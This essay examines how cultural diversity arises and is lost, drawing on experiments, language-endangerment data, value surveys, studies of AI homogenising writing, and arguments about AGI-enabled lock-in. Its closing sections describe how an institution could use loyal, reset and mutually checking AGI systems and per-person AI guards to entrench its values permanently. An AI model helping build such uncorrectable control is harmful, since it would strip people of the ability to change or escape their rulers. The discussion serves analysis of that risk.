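Borders can preserve a great deal of variety that no single person sees. Suppose 10,000 people live in 100 isolated villages of 100, and one person in a thousand innovates each round. In the long run, each village has 1.2 effective variants. No two villages make the same invention, so the whole population has 100 × 1.2 = 120. If the villages merge and everyone copies from everyone, the total eventually falls to 21, even though each villager sees more variety than before, as with the ten villages joined by a road.

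Lévi-Strauss had this problem in mind when UNESCO invited him back in 1971 to open its year against racism. He now emphasised that cultures become alike when they pool their inventions, which he already thought in 1952, when his emphasis was on what they gain. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1985) recounts in *The Uses of Diversity* that UNESCO's Director-General unexpectedly took the floor to shorten the lecture, and that Lévi-Strauss still read out the whole text, apparently at high speed.

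In the passages Geertz quotes, Lévi-Strauss says that complete communication between two cultures sooner or later ends the creativity of both. In his view, the great creative periods came when distant partners could stimulate each other, before exchange became fast and easy enough to erase their differences. True creation requires "a certain deafness to the appeal of other values". He added in a later preface that this gives nobody the right to oppress people or destroy the values they live by.

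The lecture includes no measurements, but *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports an experiment that tested a similar idea on technology. In Montpellier, 144 students played a game in groups of six, and each player had 72 attempts to improve a remedy for a virtual virus.

The players mixed ingredients three at a time, and good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. To get past a certain point, a group had to combine the third discovery from each path.

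In twelve of the groups, everyone saw the results of all five other players after each attempt. Each of the other twelve was split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, the players in a pair saw only each other's results, and then players took turns visiting other pairs for a few rounds. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members soon all followed whichever path was ahead, and they found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average. None of these groups made both third discoveries, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups made both and then combined them.

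Separation didn't always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path. The game was designed to reward variety, since nobody could advance without both discoveries, and it made learning from others easy. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more of what they knew.

Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, added such losses in a computer model. Its 600 simulated people live in one group or in 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. They occasionally invent things, copy the other members of their group with errors, and sometimes visit another group. More complex inventions are harder to copy correctly. The best arrangement depends on how many different things a person must already know in order to invent something new:

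| What an inventor needs | Known items needed to improve on an item of complexity 5 | Division that reached the highest complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No extra variety | 5 | 1 group of 600 |
| Some variety | 8 | 5 groups of 120 |
| A lot of variety | 13 | 10 groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they kept forgetting their more complex inventions. They didn't produce the most variety either, since the model allows only a few kinds of simple invention. Frequent visits cancelled the benefit of separation. When the chance of a visit rose from 1 to 10 per cent per round, ten groups that needed a lot of variety reached lower complexity, because they had all learned the same things.

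The history of the board game Go shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, the variety of openings after the Second World War was greatest when players formed many small communities and declined as they gathered into fewer, larger ones. The game also changed in other ways during those decades, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

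These results support Lévi-Strauss's claim that moderate contact is better for creativity than complete contact, at least when people create by combining things. They give less support to deafness to other cultures, because the successful groups in Montpellier needed their visitors. Geertz objects to deafness because people already live among neighbours whose minds are strange to them: "Foreignness does not start at the water's edge but at the skin's." Trying to understand others, near or far, widens what a person can think and value. This is a good reply to anyone who praises indifference, but it doesn't show that cultures can exchange everything and stay different.

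Lévi-Strauss (2007) later found some evidence against his own pessimism. In *Unesco at 60*, he still says that cultures grow distinct through long, relative isolation and limited exchange. But he also recalls the International Gothic style, which spread so widely around 1400 that it is nearly impossible to tell where many of its paintings came from. The Flemish and Italian schools, which he considers the most different in Western art, both grew out of it while staying in contact. He hoped that globalisation might likewise be producing new differences that nobody could yet recognise.

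### Tasmania's bone tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia some ten thousand years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that there were too few of them to maintain difficult skills. The argument has nothing to do with intelligence. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and most fall short, but now and then a lucky learner does better. A larger population has more learners, so its best one is likely to be luckier. The average change in skill per generation is

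−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical learner falls short and β is how much learners vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, skill grows in populations of more than about 600 people and declines in smaller ones.

Besides drift, a small community faces a second danger, which is that it can lose a skill even though everyone wants to keep it and tries to learn from the best. Knowledge is especially easy to lose when no single person holds all of it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, although nobody knew them all.

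Critics dispute both the history and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review that argues Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes, clothes and stone tools. It also reports that an analysis of other hunter-gatherer societies didn't support a link between population size and complexity. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find and learn from the most skilled person. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that in a large or poorly connected population, luck may decide whom people learn from.

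The wider evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex sets of tools. But *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less in such models under a different definition of complexity. In the 2019 experiment, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over successive rounds only when people saw those of one predecessor, perhaps because people who saw more couldn't remember them well enough to copy the best parts.

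Tasmania is therefore a poor basis for any rule about how many people a culture needs. Even if Henrich is right, the Tasmanians had no outsiders to learn from and no written instructions. A small community today could still learn from outsiders and written instructions while living apart in other ways, so isolation would harm it less than it harmed them.

### A language from the school bus

The models represent innovation as a number, μ, and leave out how people come to make something new. Linguists have watched this happen in Nicaragua. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Most grew up in hearing families and used homemade gestures, which linguists call homesign. A school in Managua opened with 25 deaf students in 1974 and became more accessible in 1979. By 1983, several hundred deaf students were attending schools in the city, though published counts differ.

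Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without anyone planning it. Their teachers wanted them to lip-read Spanish, but according to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, they could sign outside the classroom, and on the school bus and in the playground they began to agree on signs and ways of combining them. Younger children then learned the language from older ones and made it more systematic. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) compared 34 signers from three successive age groups with 16 hearing Spanish speakers, and traced the facial and body movements that mark questions to gestures that hearing Nicaraguans make. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* describes how signers moved from using words to using places in space to show which character in a story is acting.

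Isolation alone hadn't produced this language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that homesigners use their gestures with hearing people, who don't use them among themselves. The children in Managua had similar gestures, but they also had each other, and younger children kept arriving to learn from them. Their earlier isolation was a misfortune. The same study found that deaf adults who had never had a language struggled to understand that other people can hold false beliefs, so nobody should recreate those conditions to get another language.

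Contact between languages produced a new one in Lajamanu, a Warlpiri community in northern Australia. Adults mixed Warlpiri with English and Kriol, an English-based creole, when they talked to small children. According to the review *Language*, the children learned the mixture as a single system and added a new verb form that distinguishes the present and past from the future. Linguists call the result Light Warlpiri, and the generation that created it, now adults, speaks it every day.

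If Light Warlpiri eventually replaced Warlpiri, the number of languages would be back where it started, although the children would still have made something new. In both cases, adults had little control over the result. They supplied gestures, words and company, and the children used these to create a language no one had asked for.

### Do values behave like tools?

The neutral model carries over least well to moral traditions. Hahn and Bentley, in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, propose random copying as a baseline only for things that people don't value, and people care about their moral beliefs. Even so, children absorb many of their parents' moral habits before they can judge them, and a small sect can lose a teaching because the one person who understood it had no students. Drift probably affects the details of a moral tradition more than its central commitments.

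The experiments on tools depend on a score. Every player in Montpellier could see which remedy worked best, and in almost 70 per cent of cases players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Values such as chastity and equality have no score that a stranger would accept, so values, whether better or worse, should spread more slowly than tools. It is also unclear how often people can combine values the way they can join a screw and a lever to make a vice. Two communities with rival gods, for example, have nothing similar to build.

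Derex and Boyd mention that conformity can keep groups different despite migration and intermarriage, because newcomers adopt whatever most people around them do. Someone who uses an unusual tool may get strange looks, but someone who breaks a moral rule may lose friends or a livelihood, so values may survive contact better than tools. The same pressure also works against anyone who starts a new way of life, since every new value begins with a minority. Conformity can therefore protect existing cultures while preventing new ones from forming.

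A new language need not threaten existing ones, since people can speak two without contradiction, but many new values are meant to replace old ones. The signers in Managua could create a new language without any hearing person giving up Spanish. Abolitionists would have considered themselves failures if they had only added another opinion about slavery.

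## Is cultural variety now growing or shrinking?

Nobody can yet say whether generative diversity is growing or shrinking, because nobody knows how many new communities or ways of life people start each year. Researchers do know a good deal about how fast old cultures are disappearing. The world is losing languages much faster than linguists have seen new ones arise. Countries' values have moved further apart since 1981, although the change has slowed.

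### Languages that children no longer learn

Language is the best-measured part of culture, although a people can survive a change of language, as the Irish did. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,511 spoken languages, more than 90 per cent of the world's total. The study graded each language largely by who still speaks it. A language is at risk if only adults speak it, and close to extinction if only the elderly do. On this scale, 37 per cent of the languages were at least threatened, including about 300 that no longer had any native speakers.

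Bromham and colleagues then tested which of 51 conditions, from rainfall to education policy, best predicted a language's grade. They chose the predictors using part of the data and checked them on the rest, and they allowed for related and neighbouring languages tending to have similar grades. The best combination of predictors explained 34 per cent of the variation. The study leaves out massacres and the removal of children from their families, for which no consistent worldwide figures exist.

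Languages with few native speakers were the most endangered, but languages that border many others were less endangered. This suggests that contact alone doesn't make people give up their own language. Neighbours often just learn each other's. Languages were more endangered where roads were denser and schooling lasted longer. Roads may connect villages to towns where jobs require the national language, and many schools discourage any other. These are only correlations, and the schooling figures are national averages. Still, the danger to languages seems to come mostly from contact with a more powerful culture, rather than from communication between cultures in general, as Lévi-Strauss feared.

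If children have stopped learning a language, it will lose its last native speakers when today's youngest speakers die, unless somebody intervenes. Bromham and colleagues applied this reasoning to the number and likely ages of each language's speakers. They predicted that language loss would at least triple within 40 years, and that at least 1,500 languages would cease to be spoken by 2100. A third of these languages have little or no documentation, so they would leave almost no record.

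People often say a language disappears every two weeks. Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, trace this to a 1992 guess by the linguist Michael Krauss that the world might lose 3,000 of its 6,000 languages in the coming century. Another linguist, David Crystal, later turned the guess into an average of one every two weeks. Krauss thought children might already have stopped learning half of all languages, but the main catalogues now put the share at 16 to 24 per cent. Newer studies of actual disappearances suggest one every six weeks or one every thirteen. Boissonneault and Hammarström think these rates are probably too low, though they can't tell by how much.

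Even if the present rate is low, it could rise steeply. In 2025 the catalogue Ethnologue listed 1,164 languages that adults still speak but children no longer learn. If all of them fall silent over the next 80 years, the average will be

1,164 / 80 ≈ 15 a year,

or one every three and a half weeks, even if no other language joins them. In Canada, Boissonneault, Tallman and colleagues (2025), in *Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada's Indigenous languages*, project that 16 of 27 languages could lose more than 90 per cent of their speakers between 2001 and 2101.

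It is less clear how quickly other languages are losing their last child speakers. *The Scientific and Cultural Cost of Convenience Sampling* reports, based on a forecast by Bromham and colleagues, that this will happen to 72 languages a year. Ethnologue's counts suggest a slower pace so far. Its list of languages that children no longer learn shrank from 1,192 in 2014 to 1,164 in 2025. If about nine languages a year left the list because they lost their last speakers, only six or seven a year joined it.

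### Nobody registers a new culture

Ethnologue's count of living languages rose from 7,106 in 2014 to 7,159 in 2025, even though languages were disappearing during that time. Ethnologue's *Welcome to the 24th edition* explains that the total, 7,139 in that edition, changes as knowledge of the world's languages improves. The increase of about five languages a year therefore doesn't show that variety is growing.

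Linguists have documented new languages one at a time, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language and Light Warlpiri. For religions, there is at least a rough count. David Barrett, who edited the World Christian Encyclopedia, told The Atlantic in 2002 that he had identified 9,900 distinct religions and that two or three new ones appeared every day. At that rate, 730 to 1,095 a year, the total would double within fourteen years if none ended. Either the number of religions is growing very fast, or most new ones are short-lived or so close to an existing faith that a stricter definition would exclude them. The estimate is more than twenty years old and leaves out communes and secular ways of life, but it is probably the best available.

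### Canada and Hong Kong move apart

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered the 40 questions asked in every round. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, most of all for those about tolerance. It rose by 141 per cent on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is important in children. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* puts the increase across all 40 questions at 28 per cent.

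Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence among countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five rounds of the survey, which suggests that the countries added in later rounds do not alone explain the result.

Other researchers have found convergence. One study that Jackson and Medvedev discuss compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s and reported a worldwide shift towards the attitudes of rich Western countries. Another reported that individualism was rising around the world. These findings are compatible with growing differences, because attitudes can move in the same direction while the gaps between countries widen. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

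Nearby countries have become more alike, so the world may be dividing into a few large cultural regions. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries. The divergence between countries has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for every decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

These findings concern what Stirling calls disparity, and they are weak evidence about generative diversity. The researchers could only compare answers to questions that people had already thought to ask in 1981, so a value invented later can't appear in the results. The spread can also grow without any new idea, for example because Australians have become more willing to accept divorce. New ways of life usually begin in small groups, which barely affect a national average.

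### When chatbots learn from their users

AI may affect cultural variety because so many people now write and think with the help of a few similar programs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous collection of human writing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect that these models and their users form a feedback loop. Developers train a model partly on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People then become more confident because they treat the model's answers as an independent opinion, although those answers partly reflect their own. Developers train the next version on what these people write. Qiu and colleagues think this loop could reduce variety and eventually lock in false beliefs.

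They start with a mathematical model. In it, N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity from their own imperfect observations, and a single AI adviser pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

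the group recounts its old evidence faster than new observations can correct it, and it never settles on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The result depends on people not noticing that they are counting their own views twice. It also matters how trust changes with numbers, because people may give less weight to each voice as a group grows.

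Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 imaginary people, each played by a small language model. They gave each person opinions on four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised everyone's opinions, and the imaginary people consulted it and updated their own. On all four questions, the group's opinions converged near one of the extremes. The researchers had told the imaginary people how far to trust the authority, whose only information was the group's opinions. The simulation therefore shows how the loop could narrow opinion, but real people also have friends, newspapers and experiences of their own.

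For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad concepts near the root and specific ones at the tips of the branches. Variety is high if two concepts picked at random usually sit on distant branches. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion, and on what happened to variety when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend at the switch would suggest that the new version contributed to it.

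On Qiu and colleagues' main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches to new versions that they could study. The other results are more mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

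A sudden turn also wouldn't prove that the feedback loop caused it, because a new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests, whatever its training data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage. A chatbot company could test the loop more directly by giving randomly chosen users a version trained without recent user data.

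### Time is a river

Switching between chatbots won't restore variety if they all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. They also scored the similarity of answers to 100 open-ended requests, using software that represents a text's meaning as numbers, on a scale where identical texts score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

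These scores are high partly because the answers share a topic and a style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that this is enough for two answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, to score about 0.7. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the scores suggest. People have also long compared time to a river, and neither team has a reliable sample of people's answers to compare with the models'.

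Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river. Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the answers' scores on numerical measures of variety but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

### What people leave to the machine

People don't have to use a model's first answer, so their finished work may stay more varied than the models' answers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Such programs often include an arbitrary number, called a seed, that makes their random steps repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a seed used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The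 code also became more alike, but Burtch found no comparable narrowing in how contestants approached the problems.

Burtch's explanation is that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, and the rest converges. This is plausible, but a contest rewards anyone who finds a different approach. Someone who asks a chatbot how to settle a family quarrel has no such incentive, and may leave the moral judgement to the chatbot along with the wording.

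Studies differ on whether writing is changing only in style or also in content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help also changed the views people expressed. It also cites a finding that scientists who use AI publish more, while science as a whole covers fewer topics. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), product ideas from AI were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top tenth, but were also more alike.

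Some of the apparent narrowing is a measurement error. An earlier study of Reddit found that conservatives' comments became more uniform relative to their previous trend after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained. The original measure had therefore mostly detected changes in comment length. After correcting for this, Liu and Shu found that the two groups had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022 but had stopped doing so before ChatGPT appeared.

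AI can also add variety. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had people and a language model rewrite a short story about a man, his lost key and his cat. In each of 25 rounds, every place on a five-by-five grid passed its version to its neighbours. Stories in the AI-only network began as the most varied but became more alike, with many turning to themes of space and the cosmos. The mixed network started with less variety and finished with the most, apparently because the AI invented new elements while people kept old ones. The human-only network was the least varied overall. Each network produced 625 stories, one per place in each round, so each result comes from a single grid and could look different on a second run.

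The effect also depends on how varied the AI's suggestions are. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers who received plot ideas from varied AI personas produced stories roughly as varied as those of writers without AI.

### Knowing many traditions and repeating one

A language model can contain knowledge of many cultures and still make its users' work more alike. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan. In tests with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, models usually did more than 10 percentage points better when the question named the country than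 when only the language hinted at the country.

So the knowledge was there, but users had to know to ask for it. And when Veselovsky and colleagues named a country in requests for short stories, the stories became more alike and more stereotyped. They could avoid this by adjusting the model's internal calculations directly, which ordinary users can't do.

An invented example shows how variety can disappear from a model's answers while remaining in the model. Suppose people write about grief in four traditions, A to D. A model learns all four but favours the more likely answers, which we represent by squaring each tradition's share and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. Developers then train a second model only on the first one's output, and it favours likely answers in the same way. The last column gives the effective number of traditions, the same measure as in the random-copying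 model.

| Writer | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.3 |
| First model | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Second model | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% | 1.7 |

The first model can still write in tradition D if someone asks for it. But a person who just asks for a poem about grief will rarely see it, and is less likely to combine it with something else. The table exaggerates the second step, since developers can add new human writing to the training data.

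Personalised language models might keep people different from one another, and *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a formal model to work out when they would. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. If people each heard their own opinions back, they would stay different from one another but might stop changing, which would make their diversity archived, much like that of the unchanging cultures in World A.

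### How to measure the making of cultures

The most useful missing figure is turnover, or how many variants begin and end in a given period. One simple measure is

(births + deaths) / (number at the start + number at the end).

World A scores 0. World B, which loses ten cultures and gains ten each century, scores (10 + 10) / (100 + 100) = 10 per cent. But a world that lost 20 of its 100 cultures and gained none would score 20 / 180, or about 11 per cent, so researchers should also report losses and gains separately.

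To count new cultural groups fairly, researchers could choose towns and districts at random and list every religious group, commune and language community in them. They would need to return every few years, because a survey every twenty years would miss a commune that began and failed in between. They couldn't rely on histories, which mostly record the groups that succeeded. For each new group, they would need to record how much it differs from existing ones, whether its members joined freely and whether their children stay. For each group that disappears, they would need to record why, because a community whose members left for something they prefer is different from one that a government broke up.

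Surveys of values could include open questions, such as what people most want their children to learn, and track answers that nobody gave in earlier rounds. Language catalogues could show how much of each change in their totals comes from languages being discovered, being reclassified, emerging or dying out.

To study AI's effect, researchers can measure how many new ideas each additional text adds to a collection. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-generated texts gain new content more slowly than collections of human ones, even when researchers change the instructions to encourage variety. This comes closer to measuring generative diversity than an average similarity score does, but a new idea in a text isn't yet part of a culture. Researchers would also need to follow communities with and without AI for years and count the new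 customs that others adopt. Without such counts, a fall in the number of new cultures could go unnoticed for a long time, because if the number dying out fell equally, the total would stay the same.

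## Could the making of new cultures be stopped for good?

A fall in the number of new cultures would matter much less if people could always start making them again. So far they have been able to, because past attempts to stop ways of life from changing have ended or become less strict. Some philosophers and AI researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this within decades. AGI means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

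### Six centuries of the same examination

Fulkerson-Smith's review of *Origins of Moral-Political Philosophy in Early China* dates China's Hundred Schools of Thought to between 770 and 221 BCE, a time of great intellectual advances and great suffering. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares the philosophical culture of that time to molten glass, which people could still blow into many shapes. He thinks the glass had set by the Song dynasty (960–1279), making ideological change much harder, though not impossible.

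In 1313 China's Mongol rulers based the civil service examinations on the commentaries of a Song Confucian, Zhu Xi. For most of the next six centuries, anyone who hoped to enter government by examination had to master them. Criticism continued. In Naked Capitalism's *Are You Ready to Dive Deep into China's Intellectual Odyssey?* (2024), the historian Wang Hui emphasises that Song Confucians had themselves called for a return to tradition while criticising the practices of their own day. Pressure from abroad did much to end the examinations. After several military defeats, reformers persuaded the court that China needed modern schools, and it abolished the examinations in 1905, seven years before the last dynasty fell.

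The medieval Catholic Church destroyed Catharism, a dissenting sect in southern France. A crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared. The Church could not destroy Protestantism, which spread with the help of the printing press.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list the main reasons why past governments were unstable. Foreigners invaded, as the Spanish invaded the Aztec empire. Leaders died, and their successors held different views. New technology favoured different values. Sometimes a government's own soldiers and citizens rebelled. Peaceful contact with other countries could also weaken a regime. On one account, Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

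The examinations on Zhu Xi's commentaries lasted 592 years, which suggests, very roughly, a 17 per cent chance of ending in any one century. This estimate rests on a single, unusually durable case. If a lock-in has the same chance, r, of ending in every century, its chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Chance of escape per century | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years | Lasts a million years |
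|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | 93% | 50% |

For a lock-in to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the escape rate must therefore be near 0.007 per cent per century, more than 2,000 times lower than the rough Chinese figure. But a lock-in could do great harm in much less time. At an escape rate of 1 per cent per century, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, or about thirty generations, though it would almost certainly end within 100,000 years.

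### Copies, resets and guards

Finnveden and colleagues argue in three steps that AGI could make the escape rate extremely low. The first step is to store values without losing anything. Writing preserves only part of what people think. We can't, for example, ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems that new technology has created. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind that understood their values in detail and could judge new cases.

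Copying protects such a mind from damage. Suppose that each binary digit in a stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next check. If there are three copies and the majority decides, a digit comes out wrong only when at least two copies have flipped it, which has a chance of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

Five copies reduce this to 0.001 per cent. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

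The second step is to find agents that will act on the values faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, so the institution would use AGI systems that share its goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, but the problem would be easier for a ruling institution than for AI companies. The institution could ban rival systems, so its own wouldn't need to outperform them or be smarter than people.

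Even a faithful system might change as it learned about the world. The institution could keep resetting its systems to an earlier state, have several check one another, and consult an unchanged copy of the original for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. If some argument still kept changing the systems' values, a cautious institution could forbid anyone from pursuing it. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that even incoherent values might remain stable if the institution prevented progress in philosophy.

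The third step is to show that nothing outside the institution could dislodge it. Copies all over the Earth, with energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, would survive almost any natural disaster. Rebels would fail because the institution would no longer need human cooperation to run its army, police and power stations. It could also assign an AI guard to every person. In 2022, hardware that may match a human brain in processing power rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall a lot. If the institution already dominated the world, it would have no foreign enemies.

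They consider the first and third steps solid but are less sure of the second, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Their claims are mainly about what is feasible, not what people are likely to do. On their account, the institution would need to control dangerous weapons and keep people from leaving for places it did not govern, but it probably wouldn't need to control ideas. People could then go on inventing customs and beliefs if the institution's values allowed it, but they could never replace the institution and could no longer move away to start again.

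### Children who turn out as planned

Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new language unprompted, and young Quebecers left the Church their parents had raised them in. Both could happen because adults don't control what the next generation will want. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they may gain this control. He expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with this power would not need secret police to suppress dissent. Even without a dictator, each generation might give its children the moral views it felt sure of, which would end one of the main ways morality has changed.

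People might also make their own values permanent. A zealot could alter his brain so that no evidence would ever make him doubt his religion. If people stopped dying, those who held power first could keep it, along with whatever they believed at the time. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army.

None of this technology has to exist when a lock-in begins. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It makes a very large difference to the odds. A regime with a constant 5 per cent chance of losing power in each decade has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. But if it faces the same 5 per cent risk in each of 17 periods, and each period is twice as long as the one before,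 those periods cover

10 × (2¹⁷ − 1) ≈ 1.3 million years,

and its chance of getting through them all is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. The table above is therefore too optimistic about escape if rulers can keep making themselves safer.

Lock-in also becomes likely over a long enough time. If a civilisation has a constant 0.1 per cent chance per century of falling into a state that nobody can leave, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 centuries.

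People might have good reasons for taking the risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that could remove a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century, but would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control. Suppose this makes the future permanently 5 per cent worse. If an undamaged future is worth 100, refusing the world government is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 on average, and accepting it is worth 95. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, refusing would be worth 90, and the world government would be the better choice.

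### A fair division of the stars

A lock-in can take at least three forms. One value system may prevail everywhere, as in most dystopian novels. Several value systems may last side by side, each unable to change. Or a few rules may stay fixed while the cultures under them keep changing.

The last of these leaves room for generative diversity. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes its founders endorsed, such as those from voting or moral reflection. But the permitted ways to change may be too narrow. In 1860, 15 of the 33 American states allowed slavery, and amending the Constitution required the consent of three-quarters of the states, so the slave states could have blocked abolition for as long as they stayed united. The Civil War ended that deadlock. A perfectly loyal enforcer of the Constitution might have prevented the southern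 states from seceding, and so kept slavery legal.

The frozen plural settlement is easier to overlook because it looks like a success for pluralism. It could come about if space were divided among different owners. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, observes that almost all usable resources lie outside the solar system, and considers it reasonably likely that they will go to whoever seizes them first. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first owners might then keep their territory indefinitely.

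If a hundred groups existed when settlement began, a treaty could divide the reachable stars more fairly than a scramble would, by giving each group 1 per cent. To protect its heritage, each group would write its values into a constitution and build an AGI to enforce it. The groups would also set up AGI systems loyal to the treaty, which MacAskill thinks would be possible if each side could inspect the other's systems. There would be no war, and no culture would absorb another. The number of cultures, their shares and the differences between them would be the same in the millionth year as in the first, so Stirling's measures of diversity would never fall.

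A woman born five centuries after the treaty might want to found a new community. Her group's constitution forbids it, every star she could reach has an owner, and no other group has a reason to give her one. This future is the unchanging World A on a far larger scale. Yet everyone who signed the treaty could sincerely claim to have preserved pluralism, because they had preserved every culture that existed at the time.

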